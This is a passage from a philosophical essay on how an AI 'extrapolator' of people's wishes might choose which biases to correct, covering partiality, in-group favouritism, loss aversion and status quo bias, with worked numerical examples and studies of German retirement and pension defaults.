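The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that relationships can themselves give people reasons. If someone says he values a friendship for its own sake, but sees no more reason to visit his sick friend in the hospital than to visit any other patient there, it is hard to believe him. On Scheffler's view, valuing a friendship partly consists in seeing the friend's needs as giving you reasons that other people's needs don't. So if we have good reason to value our friendships, we also have reason to treat our friends differently.

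If Scheffler is right, an extrapolator can't keep friendship as a final value while removing partiality as a bias, because a friend who gave you no priority at all wouldn't be much of a friend. But his view protects only relationships that people have good reason to value, which excludes, for example, a victim's loyalty to someone who exploits her.

Singer could accept that friends should treat each other as special, on the grounds that this makes the world happier. The philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought that such justifications misrepresent what people care about. In his example, a man can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would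 save her simply because it was her.

Defenders of Singer's approach can reply that the man doesn't need to have the extra thought. He should act out of love, and philosophers can explain afterwards why it is good that people do. That is a fair answer to how he should act at the riverbank, but it is less satisfactory for an extrapolator, which has to record what the man wants for its own sake, namely for his wife to live. Suppose it instead records the philosophers' explanation, that he wants the practice of saving loved ones to continue because the practice makes people happy. If a drug could later make everyone just as happy without loving anyone in particular, the extrapolator would recommend the drug.

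### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams extends his defence of partiality towards one's wife to partiality towards humans. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Singer calls this kind of preference "speciesism" and compares it with racism and sexism. Williams denies that the preference commits us to thinking humans matter more to the universe, which has no point of view. Humans matter more to us, and he thinks "she's one of us" can be a reason to help someone.

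Racists could say the same about their own race. Williams answers that few of them relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people. People don't seem to need similar claims about animals to favour a human being. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that this is only an accident of history, since racists could drop the false claims and appeal to race directly. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by pointing out that he was describing how these prejudices have worked and never said they had to work that way.

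That is a reasonable defence of Williams, but an extrapolator can't rely on it. Once the extrapolator has corrected every false belief about other races, the only racists left will be those whose preference for their own race doesn't depend on one. There may be few of them, but they are the people Savulescu imagines, and Williams's history gives no reason to correct them.

Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary ground for concern, because it is only a matter of chromosomes or who can breed with whom. He asks us to imagine finding out that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care very much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense, which is the sense people care about. Grau seems to be right about this case, but the reply shows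 only that Savulescu's objection used the wrong definition of the group. It leaves open whether membership of the group should count once it is defined correctly.

Young children don't seem to prefer humans over animals as strongly as adults do. In a study that Marshall and colleagues describe, American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults would save one person over 100 dogs. Adults may have learned this preference, but that wouldn't show that it is mistaken.

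Williams also attacks the idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Philosophers like Singer use this figure to correct our narrower sympathies. Williams argues that taking on all that suffering would be an "unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who let it guide them would destroy the planet. Singer replies that an ideal observer would take in all the happiness as well, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose destruction. Grau thinks this misses the point, because anyone who felt so much suffering would be in torment, and the added pleasures would be little consolation.

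Singer has the stronger argument about destroying the planet. An observer could also compare amounts of suffering without feeling them, much as a doctor can decide who needs help most urgently without sharing each patient's pain. But Williams has another point that doesn't depend on the nightmare. He thinks people can widen their sympathies, and often should, by drawing on compassion they already have, but he rejects an outside authority that decides which of their sympathies are legitimate.

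Williams ends by imagining benevolent, reasonable aliens who are very good at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. An extrapolator that removes in-group favouritism offers people something similar, though it changes only its model of them. Williams thinks resisting the aliens could be an expression of loyalty, an ethical idea people already use. He asks, "Which side are you on?" Singer has objected that people ask this question in wartime to make any doubt look like treason. Williams himself acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty, so his defence of it doesn't extend to everything people do in its name.

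### From a child to a coin-flip team

A woman might favour any of these five people over a stranger: her child, her friend, a compatriot she has never met, a person of her own race, and a person who, like her, got heads in a coin toss. Hardly anyone would treat all five alike. The table applies two moral principles to them, one based on Scheffler's view and one on Singer's.

| Person she favours | What usually connects them | Does she have a relationship worth valuing? | Does favouring such people make the world better overall? |
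|---|---|---|---|
| Her child | Years of care and dependence | Yes | Yes, up to a limit |
| Her friend | Shared history and trust | Yes | Yes, up to a limit |
| A compatriot | The same laws, taxes and public services | Perhaps a weak one | Sometimes |
| A person of her own race | Often only the classification | Not because of race alone | Very rarely |
| A member of her coin-flip group | The result of a coin toss | No | No |

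The principles put the line in roughly the same place but differ in how much favouritism they allow. On Singer's view, the mother may give her daughter priority only as long as this does enough good for everyone. On Scheffler's view, she may do so for her daughter's sake, though the view doesn't specify how many strangers her daughter should outweigh.

Neither principle depends on how the group came about. Universities sometimes assign room-mates by lottery, and some of those room-mates become friends for life. Their friendship started as arbitrarily as a coin-flip group, but they now have years of shared history. Someone who calls group membership arbitrary may mean that chance put people in the group, which is true of families and countries too. Or she may mean that nothing worth valuing connects the members now. Only the latter is a reason to disregard the group.

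Race is the hardest case. *The Human Prejudice* notes that many people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, and leaves open why. One explanation is that people who face the same persecution often depend on one another for protection and help. Their race has then led them into a relationship that they may have good reason to value. Members of a dominant group usually have no similar need. On this explanation, an outsider who joined the struggle could also become "one of us".

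These arguments all rely on moral premises about which relationships are worth valuing or what makes the world better. An extrapolator could try to avoid such premises by asking whom this person would still favour after learning the facts and thinking carefully. She would almost certainly still favour her child, and would probably find it absurd to favour people who got heads. But people would differ in which groups they still favoured. The minimal group experiments also suggest that the tendency has no natural limit, because it appears even when almost nothing connects the members. If a well-informed person still prefers her own race, the psychological test keeps that preference. Someone who wants to remove it would have to say that race is a bad reason for favouring people, whatever she thinks about it.

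### Beliefs, concern and hostility

Separating three things that people call favouritism makes it easier to decide what to correct. Suppose a shop owner has two equally good applicants and hires the one from her home town. She may wrongly believe that people from elsewhere are less reliable. She may want to help people from her home town. Or she may dislike people from elsewhere and want them to do badly.

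Her belief about reliability is like Fred's belief about the diamond, and her adviser can correct it by showing her both applicants' records. Distinguishing special concern from hostility takes more work, because either would lead her to hire the same person. The schoolboys' options show how to do it. Suppose a boy gives weight *a* to each point for his own group and weight *b* to each point for the other. If he has special concern for his own group, *a* is larger than *b*, but *b* is still positive. He will then prefer 19 points for his group and 25 for the other to 7 and 1, because he likes both groups to have more. To prefer 7 and 1, he needs

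7*a* + *b* > 19*a* + 25*b*, which means *b* < −*a*/2.

So he must count each point for the other group as a loss more than half as large as the gain from a point for his own. He may hate the other boys, or he may just want to win. An adviser could similarly ask the shop owner whether she would be pleased, indifferent or annoyed if the applicant she rejected found an equally good job across the street.

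Most people seem to feel more special concern for their own group than hostility towards others. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* attributes discrimination in cooperation to favouring insiders rather than punishing outsiders, and *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* reports that, in a game where people could help their own group with or without harming the other, players cooperated with their own group instead of competing with the other, even after repeated conflict. The schoolboys' wish to come out ahead may therefore be less typical than it looks.

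Hostility is more common when groups disagree about morality. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of real groups in which people divided by moral beliefs were willing to harm the other side as well as help their own. An extrapolator can't dismiss all such hostility as confusion, because some people think the other side deserves it.

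Many people already treat helping and harming differently. *Deconstructing the Moral Circle* describes a study in which participants extended duties not to harm more widely than duties to help. Someone who thinks this way can keep her special concern for insiders and still disown her hostility to outsiders, as Fred disowned his hatred of Steve. The extrapolator could then correct her false beliefs and remove the hostility without changing her concern for family and friends. It would still have to decide how much weight to give outsiders. The weight she gives to strangers she has no quarrel with seems a sensible place to start.

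Even favouritism without hostility can do great harm when there isn't enough for everyone. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup give the example of rich countries that secured Covid-19 vaccines for their own populations before sharing them with poorer ones, which needn't have involved any ill will among their citizens. If those citizens would still put their compatriots first after learning how many people died elsewhere, the extrapolator can't call their preference a factual mistake. To override it, someone would have to argue that governments should be impartial in such cases, or that being compatriots isn't a strong enough relationship to justify the deaths.

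The shop owner's case may be easier, because she might already accept that she should be impartial. If she advertised the job as open to everyone on equal terms, she should toss a coin between the two applicants. She can still help people from her home town with her own money.

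## How the choice of corrections changes the result

The shop owner's adviser had only one tendency to consider. Most choices involve several, and an extrapolator can't assess any one correction in isolation because its effect depends on which other corrections are made.

### One choice under sixteen lists

Suppose a government programme saves 100 people a year in a woman's own country. For the same money, the government could replace it with a programme that saves 1,000 people a year abroad. To work out which she would prefer, an extrapolator uses a model of how she decides, with one number for each of the four tendencies. The numbers are assumptions, not estimates.

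- Scope insensitivity: she values saving *n* people at *n*ᵃ, where *a* = 0.5. Ten times as many people therefore matter only √10, or about 3.16, times as much to her.
- In-group favouritism: she gives each compatriot *w* = 4 times the weight of a foreigner.
- Loss aversion: if the current programme ends, her compatriots lose a rescue they would have had, and she multiplies that loss by *L* = 2.
- Status quo bias: she multiplies the value of whichever programme is already running by a further *k* = 1.5.

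She scores the current programme at *w* × *L* × *k* × 100ᵃ and the replacement at 1,000ᵃ. Dividing both by 100ᵃ, she switches if

10ᵃ > *w* × *L* × *k*.

With no corrections, the left side is 3.16 and the right side is 12, so she keeps the current programme. The extrapolator corrects a tendency by setting that tendency's number to 1. It can correct or leave each of the four tendencies, so there are 16 possible lists of corrections.

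| Tendencies corrected | 10ᵃ | *w* × *L* × *k* | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 12 | Stay |
| Scope | 10 | 12 | Stay |
| Loss | 3.16 | 6 | Stay |
| Status quo | 3.16 | 8 | Stay |
| Loss, status quo | 3.16 | 4 | Stay |
| In-group | 3.16 | 3 | Switch |
| In-group, loss | 3.16 | 1.5 | Switch |
| In-group, status quo | 3.16 | 2 | Switch |
| In-group, loss, status quo | 3.16 | 1 | Switch |
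| Scope, in-group | 10 | 3 | Switch |
| Scope, loss | 10 | 6 | Switch |
| Scope, status quo | 10 | 8 | Switch |
| Scope, in-group, loss | 10 | 1.5 | Switch |
| Scope, in-group, status quo | 10 | 2 | Switch |
| Scope, loss, status quo | 10 | 4 | Switch |
| All four | 10 | 1 | Switch |

She switches under 11 lists and stays under 5. The lists aren't equally plausible and the count depends on the assumed numbers, so the majority alone doesn't show that she should switch. For example, correcting only in-group favouritism makes her switch by only 3.16 to 3, and she would stay if *k* were 1.6. If she were as insensitive to numbers as the shoppers in the bird survey, *a* would be about 0.02, and she would switch under only 8 of the 16 lists.

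### Corrections that matter only in combination

Before any correction, the current programme is ahead by a factor of about 3.8, which is 12 divided by 3.16. Correcting scope insensitivity reduces its lead by a factor of 3.16, in-group favouritism by 4, loss aversion by 2 and status quo bias by 1.5. She switches if the factors for the corrected biases multiply to more than 3.8.

Correcting in-group favouritism is therefore enough by itself. Correcting scope insensitivity is enough only when combined with another correction, but any other will do, since the smallest combination gives 3.16 × 1.5, or about 4.7. Correcting both loss aversion and status quo bias gives only 3, so she stays.

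If an extrapolator tried the corrections one at a time, only correcting in-group favouritism would change her choice. But correcting scope insensitivity and status quo bias together reverses her choice, so the extrapolator can't rely on the individual results to avoid settling whether the other three biases are errors. Nor can we say which of those two corrections was responsible, because whichever is made second seems to change her mind.

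Scope insensitivity is probably the easiest of the four biases to call an error here, because the two programmes cost the same and so she can't be limiting her own contribution. But correcting only this bias doesn't change the result, which then depends on a second correction that is harder to justify.

The extrapolator might also correct only part of a tendency. Suppose it finds that some of the woman's favouritism comes from false beliefs about foreigners and the rest from a special concern for compatriots that she endorses. Correcting the beliefs might lower *w* from 4 to 2. She still wouldn't switch, since 3.16 is less than 6, but she would if the extrapolator also corrected her scope insensitivity.

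Status quo bias may be only an effect of loss aversion. If so, the extrapolator has three corrections to decide on, so there are 8 possible lists. Suppose the person's whole preference for the current programme comes from loss aversion, so that *L* is 3 and *k* is 1. She then switches under 5 of the 8 lists, and correcting scope alone still doesn't make her switch. But *L* may have been 2 all along, and the extrapolator may have added *k* because it counted the same reluctance twice. In that case, correcting scope alone is enough to make her switch, by 10 to 8, and she switches under 6 of the 8 lists.

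### When every list gives the same answer

The woman's case is hard partly because 1,000 is an intermediate number. If the replacement would save more than 14,400 foreigners, she would switch without any corrections, because that is over 144 times as many people and the square root of 144 is 12. Every correction makes switching more attractive, so she would switch under all 16 lists. If the replacement would save fewer than 100, she would stay under all 16.

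Some recommendations therefore stay the same under every reasonable list of corrections, while others depend on which list is used. An extrapolator can often distinguish the two without first deciding which tendencies are errors, but this requires a rough estimate of each tendency's strength and a judgment about which lists are reasonable enough to consider.

### Correcting the value of health

Health economists already correct people's answers for loss aversion, and this correction could change which treatments seem worth buying. To compare treatments, they give a year in each state of health a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to find the weight is the time trade-off. Suppose a patient expects to live ten years with back pain, and would give up at most one of those years to be free of it. Nine healthy years are then worth ten painful ones to her, so a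 year with back pain has a weight of 0.9.

If she gives extra importance to the years she would lose, she will give up fewer of them, and her answer will make back pain look milder. Suppose removing this effect lowers the weight from 0.9 to 0.8. Curing her would then be worth 0.2 for each year she lives, instead of 0.1. A health service choosing between this cure and another treatment worth 0.15 a year would switch to the cure.

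Another method, the standard gamble, measures what risk of death she would accept for a chance of full health. The two methods usually produce different weights for the same condition. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, corrected both methods for loss aversion, for how people treat probabilities, and for the possibility that the value of extra years depends on how many someone already has. After the corrections, the differences between the methods disappeared for all three conditions studied. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, extended the approach to 150 members of the public and to conditions that people consider worse than death.

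The corrected methods agree, which is good evidence that these tendencies explain why the original answers differed. It is much weaker evidence that the tendencies are errors, because if the patient's extra concern for the years she has is genuine, the two methods would agree on the wrong weight.

### Retirement in Germany

Economists have studied a real policy choice in which one recommendation holds whether or not loss aversion is an error, while another depends on whether it is. German pension letters describe a particular age as the normal time to retire. For people born in 1946 it was 65, and they were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached it as the pattern at nearby ages would suggest. Financial incentives don't explain this, because the reward for working longer goes up at that age.

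Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, attribute it to loss aversion. In their main model, workers use the normal retirement age as a reference point and count any later work as a loss of leisure. They estimate that this loss aversion affects decisions as much as an extra cost of 46% of gross pay for each month worked past that age.

That estimate describes what workers do, and it leaves open whether the loss should count when we ask what is good for them. Reck and Seibold represent this judgement with a parameter, π:

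welfare = consumption − effort of working − π × loss from working past the reference age.

If the reluctance to work past 65 is a genuine preference, π is 1 and the loss counts in full. Setting π to 0 means treating the reluctance as a bias and leaving out the loss, which amounts to putting loss aversion on the correction list.

Reck and Seibold simulate two reforms that would each delay retirement by an average of 4.5 months. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66. The other raises the delayed retirement credit from 6% to 10.44%. This credit is the increase in a person's pension for each year they work after the normal age. The table gives the effects in euros per worker.

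| Effect | Normal age rises to 66 | Credit rises to 10.44% |
|---|---|---|
| Public finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Workers' consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
| Effort of working longer | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| **Total if the reluctance is a bias** | **+7,638** | **+8,219** |
| Losses from working longer | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Smaller losses because the reference age is later | +7,946 | 0 |
| **Total if it is a preference** | **+8,749** | **−523** |

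Raising the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 is beneficial whether the reluctance to work past it is a bias or a preference, but for different reasons. If the reluctance is a bias, some people who retire at 65 would be better off working a little longer, and a later reference age leads them to do so. If it is a preference, someone who works until 67 experiences one year of loss instead of two.

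The higher credit pays people to work past a reference age that stays at 65. If their reluctance to work past that age is a bias, the payment offsets it and they retire closer to the age that suits them. If it is a preference, working longer means giving up leisure that they really mind losing. The payment slightly more than compensates them, but it costs the pension system more than they gain.

In the 2023 version of the paper, the best credit is 20.4% a year if the reluctance is a bias and 7.8% if it is a preference. Both figures are above the current 6%, because the pension system saves money when people retire later and the current credit passes on slightly too little of that saving. A small rise, to 6.48%, is a good idea on either judgement, since it would be worth €556 per worker if the reluctance is a bias and €45 if it is a preference. Whether a large rise is a good idea depends on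 whether the correction list includes the reluctance.

### How secure the retirement result is

Reck and Seibold prove that, under fairly general conditions, whether a change in the reference point helps or harms a particular person doesn't depend on whether we treat her reluctance as a bias, though the size of the effect does. They note that a policy that does better whether or not we treat the reluctance as a bias also counts as better by Bernheim and Rangel's method, which doesn't rank options when a person's choices conflict.

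The result for everyone together is less certain, because it depends on who gains and who loses. Some workers may have a second reference point, the income they would have if they worked until the normal age. They would count a lower income as a loss and delay retirement to avoid it. Raising the normal age would then make some people work too long, or increase losses for those who retire early.

Reck and Seibold use the number of people retiring just before and just after 65 to estimate that about 13% of those who retire at exactly 65 have delayed retirement to reach it. When they include these people in the model, raising the normal age to 66 is still beneficial. If the reluctance is a bias, the benefit is €7,630 per worker and the best normal age is above 68. If it is a preference, the benefit is only €2,713 per worker and the best normal age is slightly below 66.

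If the reluctance is a preference, raising the age to 66 would have done more harm than good had the share been above 18% instead of 13%. If it is a bias, the reform would have remained beneficial up to a share of about 40%. So the recommendation holds on both judgements partly because the share was low among German workers, and estimating that share requires an assumption about when they would have retired without a reference point.

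The totals also treat a euro for the government as equal to a euro for a worker. In practice, raising the normal retirement age in Germany also reduces the pensions of many people who retire before it. Including this cut in the simple model leaves the totals unchanged, but the public finances gain €10,017 per worker, while the average worker loses €2,379 if the reluctance is a bias and €1,268 if it is a preference. In either case, an extrapolation based on what that worker wants for herself would have her oppose the reform, though she might support it if the extrapolation were based on what she wants for the country.

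### Default pension contributions

When an employer offers a pension, it has to decide how much to deduct from the pay of people who make no choice. Many employees stay with this default, whatever it is, and it is often unclear why. In Goldin and Reck's *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022), the best policy depends on how we interpret their reluctance to opt out.

Goldin and Reck analyse pension choices at an American firm that adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributes, up to 6% of pay. Employees act as if opting out of the default had a cost, which averages $2,028 for someone earning the median salary of $40,000. Part of this apparent cost may be real, since comparing options takes time and effort. The rest may come from status quo bias or from never having thought about the matter, in which case opting out wouldn't make the employee worse off. In this model, π is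 the share of the apparent cost that is real, and it can take any value from 0 to 1.

If the employer can only choose a default between 0% and 15% of pay, the best default is 6% whatever share of the apparent cost is real, mainly because 6% earns the largest contribution from the employer. If the employer can also require everyone to choose for themselves, the answer depends on that share. Requiring a choice is best if the share is below 8%, or about $162 for the median employee. Above that, the 6% default is best.

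Goldin and Reck similarly prove that whenever requiring a choice is possible and people want different things, requiring one can be the best or the worst policy available, depending on how much of the apparent cost is real. If none of it is real, everyone gets the option they prefer and loses nothing by choosing, so no default can do better. If all of it is real, people who would have kept the default had good reason to do so, and requiring them to choose is worse than any default. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, likewise find that extreme defaults and reference points can look attractive if a tendency is a bias but aren't robust to the possibility that it isn't.

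Goldin and Reck suspect that the real cost is below $162. At the median employee's wage of about $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' pay, and the forms usually take less than an hour to fill in. Comparing the options takes longer, and some people may dislike it enough to pay a lot to avoid it, but $162 still seems high.

However, wrongly requiring a choice could cost employees much more than wrongly using the default. Compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their preferred option for free, the 6% default costs employees between 0.4% and 0.5% of annual pay, whatever share of the apparent cost is real. Requiring a choice costs them between nothing and 4.4%, depending on that share. An employer who thought every share from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect requiring a choice to cost employees 2.3% of pay and the default to cost them 0.4%.

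*Rationalizations and Mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) applies the same reasoning to people who stay with a health plan, don't claim social benefits, or don't move to a new neighbourhood when a programme encourages them to. An analyst can explain each behaviour by a cost that may or may not be real.

The pension case, like the woman's, may involve more than one error. Employees who choose for themselves may still save too little, perhaps because they give too much weight to the present. Some researchers estimate that fewer than half of people save the right amount, and others that more than 80% do. If employees who make their own choice save about 7% too little on average, requiring a choice is no longer the best policy, even if opting out costs nothing. An employer who corrects only the reluctance to opt out would make everyone choose, but one who also corrects for undersaving would set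 a default instead, perhaps as high as 15%.

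## Whether the choice can be made without prior values

An employer who corrects for undersaving relies on a view of how much employees really want to save. The other corrections rely on similar premises about what counts as an error. An extrapolator might still hope for a general rule for choosing corrections that doesn't depend on anyone's values, including its own.

### Why correct desires at all

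The philosopher David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who think things are good for a person because she wants them have no good reason to correct desires. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares desires to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery, because there is a correct time and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. But if whatever your watch showed became the correct time because the watch showed it, you would have no reason to charge the battery.

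Similarly, if what is good for the bird donor doesn't depend on her desires, correcting her biases might help her see what is good for her. If her desires determine what is good for her, her first answer of £50 already seems right. Enoch concludes that people who hold this second view face a dilemma. They can rely on actual desires, which often gives absurd results, or on improved desires, which gives more believable results but makes them seem to be choosing the improvements to fit answers they already had in mind.

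Sobel doubts that anyone has been fixing the answers in this way. It is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a strange choice for someone with a particular answer in mind. That is a fair defence of full information, but it doesn't work as well for a correction list, because anyone who lists in-group favouritism as a bias can predict roughly how correcting it will change people's wishes.

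Sobel's main reply is that we correct desires so that they are desires for things as they really are. His example is finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. Researchers might clean her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the aftertaste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, and without believing that one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it. The precautions make sense because there are facts about how each flavour tastes. There are also facts about what a job or a marriage would be like, and someone who wants a job only because she misunderstands it doesn't really want that job.

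Enoch argues in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains. Sobel seems to be right about information, but his reply justifies only some of the corrections an extrapolator might make. It covers the gambler who overestimates how much losing will hurt, and perhaps the donor who can't picture 200,000 birds, but not the bank customer who knows every bank's rates or the mother who knows exactly what will happen to the other five people, since their desires are already for things as they really are.

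Thinking about the facts can also change people's desires without correcting anything. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, discusses Sippy, a man who wants a gin and tonic but has been handed a glass of something else. If Sippy thought hard about this, he might start to worry about dishonest waiters and never want to drink in a bar again. It would be odd to conclude that he has no reason to order a gin and tonic now. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, thinks a simpler theory doesn't need an improved version of Sippy, because his actual desire for a gin and tonic is already a reason not to drink what's in the glass.

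Jurjako replies that Sippy's improved self only advises him, so it can take his present desires into account without having to share the fear. That sounds right, but an adviser must know which present desires to take as given, and Jurjako doesn't think this has a settled answer before people reflect. He expects people to work out the details of what counts as rational through experience and their dealings with one another. He doesn't try to define rationality without norms, or assume that all rational people would agree. An extrapolator can't leave the definition open as a philosopher can, because it needs one before it can begin.

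Enoch grants that his argument doesn't defeat theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value. An extrapolator could avoid the argument more easily than these theories can, because it needn't claim that improved desires create value. The donor asked her adviser to serve her real wishes. That request is a reason to correct her whichever theory of value is right, and it suggests letting her decide which corrections she meant.

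### Letting people choose their own corrections

Yudkowsky's proposal includes this idea in a clause requiring that people's wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI would first work out which of Fred's desires Fred would want it to count, and then count only those. It would find out whether Fred wants his hatred to count before considering what to do about Steve.

Letting each donor decide what to remove from her own wishes is the most promising candidate for a neutral rule. The extrapolator doesn't supply its own list of errors, and two donors with the same habits can receive different corrections. The rule therefore also avoids Nebel's objection to removing a bias by fiat.

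Connie Rosati has defended a similar rule for what is good for a person. As Sobel describes it, the rule uses the desires that person would have under conditions she herself finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. But the rule itself requires her to be sober and aware, so she can't use the plans she makes when drunk, even if she trusts them.

Self-chosen corrections also give special authority to a person's desires about their own desires. Fred's hatred is a desire, and so is his wish to be rid of it. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that people who base reasons on desires can't explain why a desire about desires should win over a stronger ordinary desire. We could plausibly answer that Fred identifies with his wish and is ashamed of his hatred, but this assumes that the desires a person identifies with should count for more.

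Critics of idealisation also object that it is circular and indeterminate. The circularity appears when we ask which version of a person should choose the corrections. Suppose the extrapolator asks the bank customer, as she is today, whether to correct her status quo bias. She might say no because she has never worked out what the bias costs her. If her answer is final, a simple mistake at the start will shape the rest of the extrapolation. If the extrapolator instead asks an improved version of her, it must already know how to improve her, which is what it was trying to find out. Asking a further version which improvements to use raises the same problem. The extrapolator could also stop after she has thought for a week, or for a thousand years, but a slightly longer process might always have found another mistake.

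The objection from indeterminacy is that there may be no single answer. A year in a monastery might convince the customer that attachments are a mistake, while a year looking after her grandmother might convince her that they make life worth living. If she did both, her final view could depend on which she did first. More information won't always help, because some experiences rule out others. As Sobel notes, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

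Yudkowsky accepts part of this. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, so programmers have to supply an initial definition of what people want in order to find a better one. He hopes that a merely satisfactory definition will be enough, because the AI could use it to work out which definition people would prefer. But he acknowledges that different starting definitions may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. The AI could survey the endpoints to see whether one stands out. If none does, he would accept any that led to a good future.

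Someone would still have to judge which futures are good. But Yudkowsky's tolerance is reasonable up to a point, because the endpoints may have a lot in common. Improved versions of the bank customer might disagree about where she should bank, but probably none would want her savings destroyed.

### Versions that approve of themselves

We can't settle which endpoint is right by checking whether the person approves of it once she gets there, because that test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed by a cult may sincerely approve of the methods the cult used on him.

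The problem can arise without brainwashing. Suppose 60 members of a 100-person club want rule changes to require a simple majority, and the other 40 want them to require two thirds of the votes. If the club already uses a simple majority, a proposal to require two thirds gets 40 votes and fails. If it already requires two thirds, a proposal to switch to a simple majority gets 60 of the 67 votes it needs and also fails. The outcome of letting the members decide therefore depends on which rule they start with.

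The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose the bank customer has a general status quo bias, so she adds 5 points to the value of the current state of affairs, whatever it is. The extrapolator asks whether she would like to lose this bias. She works out how much better her life would go without it, judged by everything else she cares about, and then adds 5 points to keeping it because it is part of her current state of mind. The table shows her answer for three possible values of losing the bias, and the answer she would give if she didn't have it.

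| Value to her of losing the bias | If she has the bias | If she doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | Removes it, since 8 is more than 5 | Stays without it |
| 3 points | Keeps it, since 3 is less than 5 | Stays without it |
| −2 points | Keeps it | Takes it back |

In the top row, both versions agree that she is better off without the bias. In the bottom row, they agree that she is better off with it, perhaps because it saves her the effort of constantly reconsidering. An extrapolator can follow her choice in either case. But in the middle row, each version approves of herself. The one with the bias keeps it, and the one without it sees no reason to restore it.

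A serious argument for accepting the woman's answer is that the version of her with the bias is the real one, and an extrapolator should serve real people. But the point of extrapolation was that a real person's present answer can be wrong, and hers depends on the tendency in question.

The extrapolator could adapt Bostrom and Ord's reversal test by asking the woman to imagine that a bump on the head had removed her bias last year, and asking whether she would want it back. If she gives the extra 5 points to whatever would then be current, she will say no. She would therefore approve of either state of mind as long as it was already hers, so her approval is poor evidence that she values the bias. But an extrapolator who ignores her approval for this reason is assuming that being current shouldn't count in a state's favour, which is what she was asked to judge.

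### Loyal and impartial people

In-group favouritism can also lead to two self-approving endpoints, for a different reason. Suppose a woman will have £1,000 to give away next year, and each pound does five times as much good for strangers as for her family. If she is loyal, she weights benefits to her family 10 times as heavily as benefits to strangers. A pound for her family is then worth 10 to her and a pound for strangers is worth 5, so she gives everything to her family. If she is impartial, the values are 1 and 5, so she gives everything to strangers.

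The extrapolator now asks each version which kind of person she would like to be next year. Each judges a change by its effect on what she already cares about. The loyal woman values the loyal gift at 10,000 and the impartial gift at 5,000, so she chooses to stay loyal. The impartial woman values the loyal gift at 1,000 and the impartial gift at 5,000, so she chooses to stay impartial.

The imaginary bump on the head gives a different result here. If the loyal woman imagines having lost her special concern for her family, she will want it back, because her family would get nothing. So she approves of her loyalty for the sake of people she loves, not merely because it is hers, which gives an extrapolator a better reason to respect it. But this doesn't show that she would be mistaken to be impartial, since the impartial woman, if she imagined losing her impartiality, would also want it back,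 for the sake of strangers.

Self-chosen corrections therefore work best for people like Fred, who already disown the tendency. They help less when the tendency affects how the person judges it. In a mixed case, a loyal woman might wish she were fairer to strangers. She could choose a weight between 10 and 1 for the extrapolator to use.

### Why the order of corrections can matter

If a person has several tendencies, the result may depend on which one the extrapolator asks about first. Suppose the shop owner favours people from her home town and also sticks with her current suppliers out of status quo bias. She would give up the favouritism because she believes she ought to be fair, and she values that change at 6 points, more than the 5 that her status quo bias adds to keeping things as they are. Losing her status quo bias would bring her better bargains, worth 3 points. It would also lead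 her to buy more from her home town, worth another 4 points to her, but only while she favours people from there.

If the extrapolator asks about status quo bias first, losing it is worth 7 points, so she gives it up, and then gives up the favouritism too. If the extrapolator asks about favouritism first, she gives that up, but losing the status quo bias is then worth only 3 points, so she keeps it. Asking her again doesn't change either result, because in the first case she has no reason to want the bias back, and in the second she still has too little reason to lose it.

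The extrapolator could ask her about both at once. But asking this way is also a decision about procedure, and she hasn't said how she wants that decision made.

A cautious extrapolator might proceed in small steps and require her approval at each one. This would rule out many strange results, but a series of approved steps can still lead somewhere she would originally have hated. Yudkowsky's example is America in 1800. Abolitionists would have been glad to learn that slavery had ended by 2000, but he thinks most of them would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Letting people in 1800 veto the final result might have prevented a great improvement, but if the starting person has no veto, the steps could lead somewhere much worse. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted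 outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would need to be broad-minded enough to accept some shocking changes, and would need some standard for deciding which ones.

### Fallback rules

An extrapolator that can't find a neutral way to choose corrections could try to limit the damage from choosing badly. At least five rules are available for this, and each relies on a value of its own.

| Rule | What it assumes |
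|---|---|
| Correct only false beliefs | People have authority over their goals but not over the facts |
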